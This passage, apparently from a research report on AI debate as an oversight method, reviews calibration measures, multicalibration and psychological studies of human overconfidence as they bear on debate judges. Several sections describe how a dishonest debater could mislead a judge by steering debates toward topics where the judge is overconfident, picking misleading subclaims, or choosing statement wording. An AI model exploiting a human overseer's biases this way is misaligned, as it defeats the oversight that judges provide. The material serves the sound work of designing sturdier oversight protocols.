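If the judge is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so their products average zero. If the judge is overconfident around 0.9, neighbouring errors tend to be negative together, so their products tend to be positive. On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error. Chatterjee and Barber compared it with binned estimates for four language models that classify product reviews. RankECE came closer overall, and the binned estimates depended heavily on the number of bins.

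The method still needs a lot of data. By Chatterjee and Barber's formula, the standard error for a calibrated judge with evenly spread probabilities is about 0.018 at 100 subclaims. A judge would have to rate about 900 subclaims before a standard test had a 50% chance of detecting a calibration error of 0.01. Chatterjee and Barber also restate a proof that no estimator can be accurate for every possible pattern of error, however large the sample, because a judge's errors could in principle alternate over tiny differences in probability. This is unlikely to matter for human judges, since people don't mean different things by 0.701 and 0.702.

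Another approach uses the fact that calibration error is how much the score would improve if the probabilities were corrected. *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction from some judgments and measures how much it improves the score on others. A badly learned correction can make the estimate of calibration error too low, but not too high.

An analyst with few judgments can also assume a simple shape for the calibration curve. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* does this with log odds, where the log odds of *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

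log odds of truth = *α* × log odds of stated probability + *β*.

Perfect calibration means *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, and *α* below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. In the group that saw the cautious classifier, the average *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55. For a person with the group's average values, a stated probability of 0.9 corresponded to a true rate of about 68% before and 77% afterwards. *α* and *β* can describe a general tendency to be too extreme or to lean toward yes, but not an error that occurs only near 0.9.

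### Effects of the base rate

A Brier score means little without the base rate. If 95 of 100 subclaims are true, a judge who knows only that can answer 0.95 for every subclaim and score 0.0475, far better than Judge B's 0.21. When judges rate different sets of subclaims, differences in their scores may therefore come from the subclaims rather than the judges' skill.

The wording of subclaims also affects base-rate uncertainty and resolution. Suppose the 50 subclaims that Judge B rated 0.3 are each changed to their opposite, so that "the study is sound" becomes "the study is not sound". Judge B now rates these 0.7, and 30 of them are true. The Brier score is still 0.21 and Judge B knows as much as before, but the base rate is now 0.7, the base-rate uncertainty has dropped to 0.21, and the resolution has dropped from 0.04 to 0.01. For this reason, Lichtenstein and colleagues consider the base-rate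 term meaningful for repeated forecasts of one event, such as rain, but not for a mixed set of questions whose order or wording is arbitrary.

A change in the base rate can make a calibrated judge overconfident. Corrected Judge B gives 0.8 to two-thirds of the true subclaims and a quarter of the false ones. Suppose debaters learn to bring weaker subclaims, and only 60 out of 200 are now true. If the judge sorts them as well as before, 40 true and 35 false subclaims will get 0.8, so only 53% of those will be true. The results of a calibration test done before the debaters' training would no longer apply to the judge's answers.

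### Calibration within groups

Opposite errors on different kinds of subclaim can cancel out, even when the judge gives every subclaim the same probability. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to a hundred subclaims and 80 are true. Of the 50 about patients who left the trial, 48 are true, and of the 50 about statistical methods, 32 are true. The calibration curve is perfect at 0.8, but the judge is underconfident by 0.16 on the first topic and overconfident by 0.16 on the second. A dishonest debater can exploit that overconfidence by steering every debate to statistics.

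Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, for a similar problem in algorithms that make decisions about people. A lender's algorithm could give everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. It would be perfectly calibrated for the community but would still deny loans to members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration requires that, within every group in a chosen collection of possibly overlapping groups, the share of positive outcomes among cases given probability *v* be within a small tolerance of *v*. To meet this standard for both topics, the judge in the example would have to say about 0.96 for subclaims about patients who left and 0.64 for subclaims about statistics.

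The collection can't include every possible group, because one such group is the 20 false subclaims, and only a judge who knew all the answers could be calibrated on it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore count only groups that some limited computation could pick out in advance. In their example, a forecast gives an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was too high on the first city's two dry days, but that group doesn't count because nobody could have known beforehand which days those would be.

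In debate, a strong AI system may recognise a kind of flawed subclaim that the judge has no concept of. The judge may be badly overconfident about such subclaims without anyone having thought to test for this.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate rests on nearly the same idea. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical board that checks a program's survival predictions. The board sees patients' files and the program's probabilities, together with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from those probabilities. The predictions pass if no test available to the board can distinguish the real outcomes from the drawn ones. The paper proves that passing is equivalent to multicalibration over a closely related collection of groups. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a close variant of this test in which the prover replaces the board, so their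 estimator has to be calibrated within every group that the prover can pick out.

A machine can plausibly meet this standard, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated predictor need be only slightly more complex than the tests that define the groups. Checking whether a person meets it is much harder. Suppose subclaims have ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the manufacturer paid for the study, and each group is defined by the answers for four of them, which makes 3,360 groups. If the features are independent and evenly split, each group holds a sixteenth of the subclaims, so a tester needs about 800 judgments at each stated probability to have 50 in every group. Even then, at the usual 5% threshold, a perfect judge would look miscalibrated by chance in about 170 groups.

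### Knowing when one's own answer is wrong

Resolution, in Murphy's sense, is how well a judge's probabilities separate true subclaims from false ones. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a judge's confidence separates the judge's own right answers from the wrong ones. Some psychologists use "resolution" for this second property, which can confuse readers. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, for example, defines resolution as the correlation between confidence and performance.

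Judge B's resolution of 0.04 comes entirely from sorting subclaims into "true" and "false". Judge B gives the same confidence, 0.9, to all 50 subclaims called true, so the confidence can't be used to find the ten mistakes among them. Suppose Judge C gives the same true-or-false answers, but says 0.9 for 30 of those 50 and 0.65 for the other 20. Of the 30, 27 are true, and of the 20, 13 are true. Judge C is no better at telling true from false, but the mistakes are easier to find because 10% of the more confident answers are wrong, against 35% of the less confident ones.

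A plain correlation between confidence and accuracy is a poor measure of this because it also picks up habits such as a general tendency to report high confidence, as Fleming and Lau (2014) explain in *How to measure metacognition*. They review measures from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from a leaning toward one answer. The theory's basic measure of ability, *d′*, is the share of true subclaims the judge accepts minus the share of false ones the judge accepts, after each share is converted to a position on the normal curve. Judges B and C both accept 40 of the 60 true subclaims and 10 of the 40 false ones, so both have a *d′* of about 1.1.

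The corresponding measure for confidence is meta-*d′*. *Contested science* applies it to people interpreting scientific evidence and defines it as the *d′* that would produce a person's observed confidence ratings if they had ideal insight into their own answers. A meta-*d′* of zero means that the person's confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If meta-*d′* equals *d′*, their confidence reflects all the information behind their answers.

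UK AISI's suggestion of giving less weight to a judge's less confident ratings relies on this kind of sensitivity. Calibration still needs its own test, because meta-*d′* is designed to ignore the overall level of confidence. A judge who says 99% when right and 95% when wrong distinguishes right answers from wrong ones perfectly. But if that judge is right 70% of the time, their average confidence is 28 percentage points too high, and a protocol that took the stated probabilities at face value would treat every wrong answer as 95% likely to be right.

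## How overconfident people are, and why researchers disagree

On two-choice quiz questions, people's average confidence typically exceeds their share of correct answers by about nine percentage points. Psychologists have found this repeatedly since the 1970s but dispute its cause. Some think people search for evidence in a biased way or weigh it badly. Others think quiz writers pick too many misleading questions, or that random error makes calibrated people look overconfident. In a debate, judges will be too sure of most subclaims if the cause is poor reasoning. If the cause is the choice of questions, judges may do well on ordinary subclaims but badly on the ones a debater selects.

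### Quiz questions and the hard-easy effect

In an early experiment, 40 members of the US armed forces answered 50 questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. They gave a probability from 0.5 to 1 that each answer was correct, and were substantially overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues found nearly the same calibration curve for employees of a research institute and for British undergraduates.

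How overconfident people are depends on how hard the questions are. Across one set of 16 experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (0.91), so people noticed when questions were hard but adjusted their confidence too little. This left them overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. The shift from overconfidence to underconfidence usually comes when people answer about 75% of the questions correctly.

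Mixing hard and easy questions in one test might have caused the pattern, so Lichtenstein and colleagues gave 48 people only hard questions and 45 others only easy ones. The calibration curves hardly changed. Stuart Oskamp found a similar pattern outside quizzes when he asked students and clinical psychologists to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychiatric or medical cases. They were overconfident overall but slightly underconfident on the easiest cases, where they were right 87% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.

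In 2008, Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence: overestimation (thinking you scored eight out of ten when you scored six), overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than other people) and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are accurate). Overprecision matters most for subclaims. For a yes-or-no subclaim, it amounts to overestimating one's chance of being right. Overprecision and overestimation differ when a judge estimates a quantity, such as how many patients left a trial. When experimenters ask for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of true values fall outside them.

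### Sixty thousand judgments by security officials

Most of the early participants were students answering trivia. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They took the survey as part of their coursework at four military colleges. Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most gave probabilities from 0% to 100%, and the survey collected 63,130 judgments.

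Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident. In a preprint of the article, Friedman compares them with 775 online workers who took one of the same surveys, and with the volunteers who forecast world events for the Good Judgment Project:

| Stated probability | True, officials | True, online workers | True, Good Judgment Project |
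|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their excess certainty hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by moving every answer closer to 50%.

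A short warning about overconfidence improved officials' scores. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and looking at a calibration curve that showed this. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not read the warning (lower is better). Their answers were also more cautious, averaging 23 percentage points from 50% rather than 28, and this accounts for about 91% of the improvement. The warning therefore did little to help them tell true statements from false ones. Even the warned group scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so the study did not measure whether the benefit lasted.

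The officials also leaned toward believing whatever statement they were given. For 280 questions, Friedman randomly gave each person one of two opposite versions. For example, one version asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other asked whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of the 280 questions. If debate judges have the same bias, a debater can raise the probability that a study is sound by ten percentage points by asking whether it is sound rather than unsound.

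Friedman's officials gave quick answers to survey questions, and people may do better in their real work. Friedman cites an analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which turned out to be underconfident, and suggests that an organisation's procedures may correct or even overcorrect its members' overconfidence. A debate judge has more time and more argument to read than those officials had, but usually lacks the review and professional habits of an intelligence office.

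### Biased search and badly weighed evidence

One explanation for overconfidence is that people pick an answer and then think mainly of reasons for it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested this with 68 volunteers, who answered ten questions in the usual way and ten more after listing every reason they could find for and against each answer. When they listed reasons, their share of correct answers rose from 63% to 67%, their average confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.70, and their overconfidence dropped from 9 points to 3.

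The listing always came second, so practice or extra effort might have explained the gain. In a follow-up experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing (overconfidence went from 9.8 points to 9.4), presumably because people had already thought of one. Writing a contradicting reason significantly reduced calibration error, from 0.015 to 0.009. Overconfidence also fell, from 7.4 points to 5.2, but that change could have been due to chance. Writing one reason of each kind had no clear effect, and the reasons against often only qualified the reasons for.

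In the lists from the first experiment, people's confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, and not at all with the strength of reasons for the rejected one. People also listed more reasons for answers than against them, which may help explain why Friedman's officials tended to favor the statement they were judging. A debate gives judges the opposing reasons they would otherwise neglect, though a judge who has already picked a side may still discount them.

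Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed in 1992 that people attend too much to the strength of evidence, meaning how striking it is, and too little to its weight, meaning how reliable it is. Suppose 60% of patients recover if a drug works and 40% recover if it does not, and both possibilities start out equally likely. In a small trial, 9 of 12 patients recover, and in a larger one, 55 of 100 do. The small trial has the more striking recovery rate, 75% against 55%, but its result puts the odds that the drug works at about 11 to 1, while the larger trial's result puts them at about 58 to 1. Someone who judges by the recovery rates will be too confident that the drug works after seeing the small trial and not confident enough after seeing the larger one.

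Griffin and Tversky used this idea to explain the hard-easy effect. Biased search explains the effect less well, because people who always look for reasons to support their answer should be overconfident on easy questions too. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) raise this objection in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, and ask whether people are supposed to start searching for contrary evidence once they get more than 75% right.

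### Misleading questions

In the early 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting, and separately Peter Juslin, argued that people's confidence is about right for the world they know, but that quiz questions are not typical of that world. People often answer with a rule of thumb. Asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, someone may reason that colder cities are usually farther north and choose New York. The rule works for most pairs of cities, so moderate confidence is reasonable, even though Rome is farther north. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, so they choose many for which a good rule fails.

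To test this, researchers define a whole set of things, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 people, and draw the questions from it at random. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 results from random samples like this with 95 from quizzes whose authors had chosen the questions in other ways:

| | Chosen questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Share correct | 0.64 | 0.72 |
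| Overconfidence | 0.09 | 0.01 |

People were equally confident in both cases but got fewer of the chosen questions right.

Griffin and Tversky replied that the random questions were easier. They drew random pairs of US states and asked which had the higher voting rate or the better-educated population. People got only about half of these right and were overconfident. Juslin and colleagues objected that this test was almost bound to show overconfidence, because when the lowest confidence people can report is 0.5 and they are right half the time, their average confidence can only be too high or exactly right.

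They then compared chosen and random questions of equal difficulty. Where people got about 65% right, they were overconfident by 0.10 on chosen questions and by 0.05 on random ones. Choosing the questions therefore seems to increase overconfidence by more than the added difficulty explains, but it does not account for all of the overconfidence on hard questions. Juslin and colleagues are a party to this dispute, and about half of the random samples came from their laboratory. They quote a 1997 commentary by Gideon Keren, which concluded that several experiments had found overconfidence even with carefully randomised questions.

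Predictions offer another test, because a question writer who does not know the outcome cannot choose a question for its surprising answer. The results conflict. Before President Nixon's visits to China and Russia, 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of various outcomes, and Lichtenstein and colleagues describe their calibration as remarkably close to perfect. But the officials Friedman studied were more overconfident about the future than about current facts. Question writers can still choose events that sound more likely than they are, and Friedman notes that the predictions may have been harder than the questions about current facts.

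### Random error that looks like overconfidence

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that random error can produce the same patterns. People do not turn a feeling of confidence into a number in exactly the same way each time. Consider a judge whose private beliefs are perfectly calibrated but whose stated probabilities vary at random. The judge has no idea about 100 questions and is sure of the answers to 100 others:

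| | No idea | Sure |
|---|---|---|
| Private belief in the chosen answer | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share correct | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Stated 60 times | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Stated 20 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Stated 20 times | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average stated probability | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Apparent overconfidence | +0.06 | −0.06 |

The judge looks overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones because errors at each end of the scale can go in only one direction. Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of these errors from almost 40,000 answers and got the same figures, about +0.06 and −0.06 for the two ends.

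A scale from 0 to 1, like the one Friedman used, makes the problem worse. If a judge believes 0.5 but writes 0.3 or 0.7 at random, either answer counts as 0.7 confidence in one side, and the judge is right half the time. Noise alone makes the judge look overconfident by 0.20.

Chance also affects the measure of difficulty. Suppose people are 75% confident on several sets of questions and would be right 75% of the time in the long run, but by luck they get 70% right on some sets and 80% on others. The 70% sets will look hard and people will seem overconfident on them, while the 80% sets will look easy and people will seem underconfident. To avoid this, an analyst can use half of the questions in each set to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

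Juslin and colleagues made both corrections to 17 of their own random samples. Before the corrections, overconfidence was about six percentage points higher on sets where people's accuracy was ten points lower. Afterwards the difference was two points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They warn that errors in the two corrections could add up. If the result holds, the hard-easy effect gives little support to Griffin and Tversky's explanation, although experiments that vary strength and weight directly could still support it.

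Random error probably can't fully explain Friedman's findings. As the officials' stated probabilities rose from 10% to 90%, the share of true statements rose only from 32% to 57%, or about 0.31 points per point of stated probability. If the officials' private beliefs were calibrated, about 69% of the variance in their answers would be random error. Since their answers lay about 0.25 from 0.5 on average, the error variance would have to be at least 0.04. Juslin and colleagues put it at 0.02 in quiz experiments, though the comparison is rough because the quizzes used a different scale. But neither random error nor misleading questions can easily explain why the probabilities of opposite statements added up to 110%, since exactly one statement in each pair should be true and random errors should cancel out.

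The cause affects the remedy, because averaging several judges reduces noise but not an error that they all share.

Even a perfectly rational judge can look badly calibrated when subclaims depend on one another. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) reviews theorems about judges who do not learn the outcomes as they go. Such a judge should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if the judge regards them as independent. For example, fifty subclaims might all depend on one blood test, which the judge thinks is 80% likely to be valid. The judge reasonably gives each subclaim 0.8, but either all fifty are true or none are. Quizzes on many unrelated facts mostly avoid this problem. Subclaims from a single argument often share premises, so fifty of them may count as little more than one observation, and a calibration test for debate needs many separate arguments.

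### When an opponent picks the subclaims

If the choice of questions causes much of the overconfidence in quizzes, debate is an unfavourable setting for calibration, because a dishonest debater chooses misleading subclaims on purpose. In the quizzes, people were right about 72% of the time on random questions and 64% of the time on chosen ones. A quiz writer could cause that drop by being only about one and a half times as likely to pick a question that people get wrong as one they get right. If a debater were three times as likely to pick a subclaim the judge would get wrong as one the judge would get right, the judge would be right only 46% of the time. If the judge's confidence stayed at 0.73, as it did in the quizzes, the judge would be overconfident by 27 percentage points.

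The subclaims that reach a judge will also tend to be hard ones, where people are most overconfident. Debaters have little reason to dispute a statement that anyone can check at a glance.

An honest debater has the opposite incentive, to look for subclaims that the judge will get right. The same judge could therefore be overconfident about subclaims chosen by a dishonest debater and underconfident about those chosen by an honest one. A general warning like Friedman's would make the judge more cautious in both cases, weakening the honest debater's best evidence as well as the dishonest debater's.

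Researchers could measure the effect of choosing subclaims by comparing the same judges' overconfidence on subclaims that trained debaters chose and on a random sample from the same arguments. Reversing the wording of a random half of the subclaims could separate this effect from the tendency to believe whatever a statement asserts.

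## Probabilities near zero and one

When a long argument needs every step to hold, each step must be nearly certain for the conclusion to be likely. If an argument has 20 independent steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.01. For the conclusion to reach 0.9, each step needs a probability of about 0.995. People judging such arguments therefore mostly estimate probabilities near one, where small errors in each step quickly add up to a large error in the conclusion.

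Suppose the argument that study 17 is sound has 20 steps, and a judge assigns each a probability of 0.99. The product of these probabilities is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If steps of this kind are actually true 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Overstating the probability of each step by four percentage points therefore makes a conclusion that is probably false seem likely.

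When a judge assigns 0.99 to steps that are correct 95% of the time, the usual measures show only a small error. The squared gap is 0.04², or 0.0016, about a sixth of Judge B's calibration error in the earlier example. But one step in twenty is wrong, when the judge expected one in a hundred. With 100 answers at 0.99, a standard test has about a 74% chance of detecting the problem. If the judge says 0.999 and is wrong five times as often as expected, the test needs about a thousand answers for the same chance of detection.

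If the errors were not independent, the 0.36 could be anything from 0 to 0.95. If the errors were independent but the conclusion needed only any 15 of the 20 steps to be correct, its probability would be about 0.9997.

### Errors at odds of a thousand to one

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied extreme confidence in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), starting with general-knowledge questions in several formats. Answers that people called certain were wrong about 20% of the time. But a person who writes a probability of 1.00 may only mean "very sure", because the scale stops there. The researchers therefore asked for odds, which have no upper limit. They showed 66 people 106 pairs of causes of death, and asked which cause in each pair was more common in the United States and what the odds were that the answer was right.

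| Stated odds of being right | Errors the odds imply | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 9% | 34% |
| 100:1 | 1% | 27% |
| 1,000:1 | 0.1% | 19% |
| 10,000:1 | 0.01% | 13% |
| 100,000:1 | 0.001% | 15% |
| 1,000,000:1 | 0.0001% | 10% |

People generally made fewer errors when they gave higher odds. For stated odds from 100:1 to 10,000:1, the log odds of being right were about a fifth of the stated log odds. A judge who gave odds of 1,000:1 to each of 20 steps would give the conclusion a probability of 0.98. If the steps were right 81% of the time, as in this experiment, the conclusion's probability would be about 0.015.

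Because participants might not have understood odds, the researchers began a further experiment with a lecture on what odds mean and a warning about overconfidence. Participants then used extreme odds less often, but they were still wrong much more often than their odds implied.

The researchers also offered participants a bet on the answers to which they had given odds of 50:1 or more. For each of these answers, a participant would draw a chip from a bag in which 2 of 102 chips were red, and win a dollar if it was red. The participant would pay a dollar for each of the answers that was wrong. The bet was fair or better for anyone whose odds were accurate, and most people accepted it. With 50 such answers and an error rate of 15%, a participant would on average win about $1 and lose $7.50.

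Some of the pairs were misleading because newspapers report killings far more often than deaths from diabetes, so the previous section's objection to quiz questions applies here too. Slips also matter, because someone who ticks the wrong box once in a hundred answers can't be right often enough to justify odds of a million to one. But slips are unlikely to explain errors on one answer in ten.

Experts have made similar errors in forecasting events whose outcomes were still unknown, so nobody could have selected the events for their surprising outcomes. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting, published in 2005, about 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not.

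### Why people misstate extreme probabilities

Part of the problem is that percentage scales compress differences near zero and one. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten, enough to take someone from 0.5 to 0.91. On a percentage slider, going from 0.99 to 0.999 covers less than 1% of the line, while going from 0.5 to 0.91 covers 41%. If the slider accepts only whole numbers, people can't enter 0.999.

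People also round, so an answer of 0% may come from someone who thinks an event has a 0.3% chance or from someone who thinks it can't happen. To distinguish the two, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people to estimate their chances of catching swine flu, and of dying from it if they did. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% got a second question with finer options in that range. Fewer people then answered 0%, and the revised answers better predicted people's attitudes and the precautions they reported taking.

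Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, often show a cluster of answers at 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that some people use "fifty-fifty" to say they have no idea, and that the cluster disappears when the form lists the possible answers. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, treat the excess answers as uses of the phrase rather than numerical estimates, and look for ways to redistribute them over the rest of the scale. In the 20-step argument, a single 0.5 that means "no idea" lowers the conclusion's probability from 0.82 to 0.41.

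Even when people can see the relevant proportion, they tend to distort it. A common model, which Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney proposed and *Probabilistic Inference* applies to reasoning from evidence, is a straight line in log odds:

log odds of judged probability = *γ* × log odds of *p* + (1 − *γ*) × log odds of *p*₀.

Here *p* is the actual probability, *p*₀ is the probability that people judge correctly, and *γ* is the slope. If *γ* is 1, there is no distortion. If *γ* is below 1, people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If it is above 1, they do the reverse.

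In experiments on gambles, slopes are usually well below 1. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu (1999) estimated 0.44 from the median choices of their participants, with a *p*₀ of about 0.39. On that curve, a 1% chance counts as about 9% and a 99% chance as about 85%. If a judge's stated probabilities followed the same curve, 20 steps that each deserved 0.99 would give the conclusion about 0.04 instead of 0.82, and the judge would reject a sound argument. (Choices between gambles reflect attitudes to money as well as beliefs, so this is only an illustration.)

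Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, attribute the distortion to people making sensible guesses from noisy impressions of a probability. Near 0 or 1, a guess can be far off in only one direction, which pulls estimates inward. People also seem to perceive probabilities more precisely near the ends than in the middle. A noisy impression of 0.95 then fits a wider range of values below 0.95 than above it, so the best guess shifts down. Estimates also move toward values the person has come to expect.

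To compare explanations, Tong and colleagues reanalysed data from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots in a picture were a certain colour. Models that assumed the same precision for all proportions fitted worse than a model that estimated precision from the data. In a new experiment, most pictures had one of two typical proportions, and people's expectations adapted to them. Similarly, a debate judge who has mostly seen doubtful subclaims might rate a nearly certain one too low.

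These results differ from those of the 1977 study, in which people's odds were far too extreme, but the tasks were also different. People can see the dots, whereas they have to judge their own knowledge when they answer a quiz question. They tend to give more extreme probabilities when they see uncertainty as a gap in knowledge than when they see it as chance. The same person can have a slope below 1 in one task and above 1 in another. Most subclaims in a debate, such as whether study 17 is sound, resemble quiz questions because the answer is already fixed. A correction that organisers estimated from lotteries or dots could therefore push judges' answers in the wrong direction.

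### Percentages, odds and other ways to ask

The format of a question can change answers about rare events enormously. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks*, college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and filled in the *X* in "1 in *X*". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

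For comparison, in the institute's forecasting tournament, the median domain expert said 6% and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate short-term predictions, said 1%. Four months of discussion didn't materially change either group's forecasts, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). So the change of format shifted the public's answers by far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters.

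Nobody knows which of the public's two answers is closer to the truth. The follow-up changed the examples as well as the format, and either could have anchored people's answers. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect among the tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed views on the risks.

The "1 in *X*" scale has performed poorly for ordinary risks. In one study, 100 veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students estimated the chances of six events on four scales, then did so again about two weeks later. Two scales were plain lines, one had a drawn magnifying glass that spread out the range from 0% to 1% logarithmically, and the fourth was "1 in *X*". Estimates on the "1 in *X*" scale agreed least with people's own rankings of the events and were the least consistent over time, and the scale was the hardest to use.

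The magnified scale let people give smaller probabilities. The median estimate of the chance of becoming a parent of sextuplets was 1 in 100 on a plain line and 1 in 100,000 on the magnified one, while answers about likely events, such as catching a cold, did not change. But answers on the magnified scale matched people's own rankings only about as well as answers on the plain lines did. The result supports using such a scale to record very small probabilities, but it doesn't establish that the recorded probabilities are accurate.

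*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* studied avalanche warnings in Scotland. In some cases, people gave lower answers when asked for a frequency, such as how many slopes out of 100 would have an avalanche, than when asked for a percentage. Whether they counted slopes or days made no significant difference. Here too, a lower answer isn't necessarily a better one.

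Verbal phrases are too coarse for long arguments. The standard vocabulary of US intelligence agencies defines "almost certain" as 95% to 99%, the same two values compared in the 20-step example. If a judge calls every step "almost certain", the probability of the conclusion could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.82. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that readers' interpretations agreed more closely with such a standard when they saw numbers, with or without the phrase, than when they saw only the phrase. Numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones.

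Those participants were reading other people's probabilities, whereas judges have to produce their own. In survey experiments with national security professionals, asking for numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate respondents. Organisers still need numbers if they want to multiply the probabilities of an argument's steps or correct a judge's answers later. For rare errors, the best-supported format is a percentage scale with visible options and a finer follow-up question for answers near either end.

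### What a confident mistake costs

The Brier score gives judges little reason to distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. The logarithmic score gives them much more. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what turned out to be the case. As with the Brier score, lower is better and honest reports do best on average, but confident mistakes cost far more:

| Stated probability | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Logarithmic, if true | Logarithmic, if false |
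|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

A judge who says 0.999 instead of 0.99 and is wrong loses an extra 0.018 on the Brier score and an extra 2.30 on the logarithmic score. The Brier score can't exceed 1, and a wrong estimate of 0.99 already scores 0.98. The logarithmic score rises by 2.30 each time the probability the judge gave to the actual outcome falls tenfold.

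This makes the logarithmic score more suitable for arguments that depend on every step. But a single probability of 1 on a false subclaim gives the judge an infinitely bad average, however good the other answers were. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training AI forecasters, advises never assigning 0 or 1 to anything that is not truly impossible or certain.

Organisers can enforce this with a cap that changes any answer above 0.99 to 0.99 and any answer below 0.01 to 0.01. The worst possible score for a single answer is then 4.61. For answers like those given at 1,000:1 in the 1977 study, which were right 81% of the time, the cap would improve the average logarithmic score from 1.31 to 0.88. That is still worse than the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time, because the cap leaves most of the overconfidence in place. Replacing these answers with 0.81, the rate at which they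 were right, would bring the score down to 0.49.

A cap also penalises judges who have good reason to be sure. For a subclaim stated at 0.999, the cap worsens the score by 0.009 when the judge is right and improves it by 2.30 when the judge is wrong. It improves the average score if such answers are wrong more than about once in 255 times. The participants in 1977 were wrong far more often than that, but a judge checking whether a number in a table matches one in the text might not be.

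In long arguments the loss can be much greater. If each of 100 independent steps has a probability of 0.9999, the conclusion has a probability of 0.99. Capping every step at 0.99 lowers that to 0.37. Under this cap, any argument that needs 69 or more independent steps gets a probability below 0.5, however certain the steps are. Organisers can avoid this by applying the cap only when they score judges and using the original answers for the argument itself, but they then need another way to correct answers that are too extreme.

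## Confidence that a step of reasoning is valid

A judge who reads one step of an argument may have to decide whether a statement is true, or whether it follows from the statements before it. The answers can differ, as in an example from Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*:

> All flowers have petals. All roses have petals. Therefore, all roses are flowers.

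The conclusion that roses are flowers is true, but it does not follow from the premises, because roses could be some other thing with petals. People often miss this. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) gives a version in which the flaw is easier to see: flowers need water, humans need water, so humans are flowers.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion. "Every drug that doctors prescribe works, and doctors prescribe this one, so it works" is valid, but the first premise is false, so the drug may not work.

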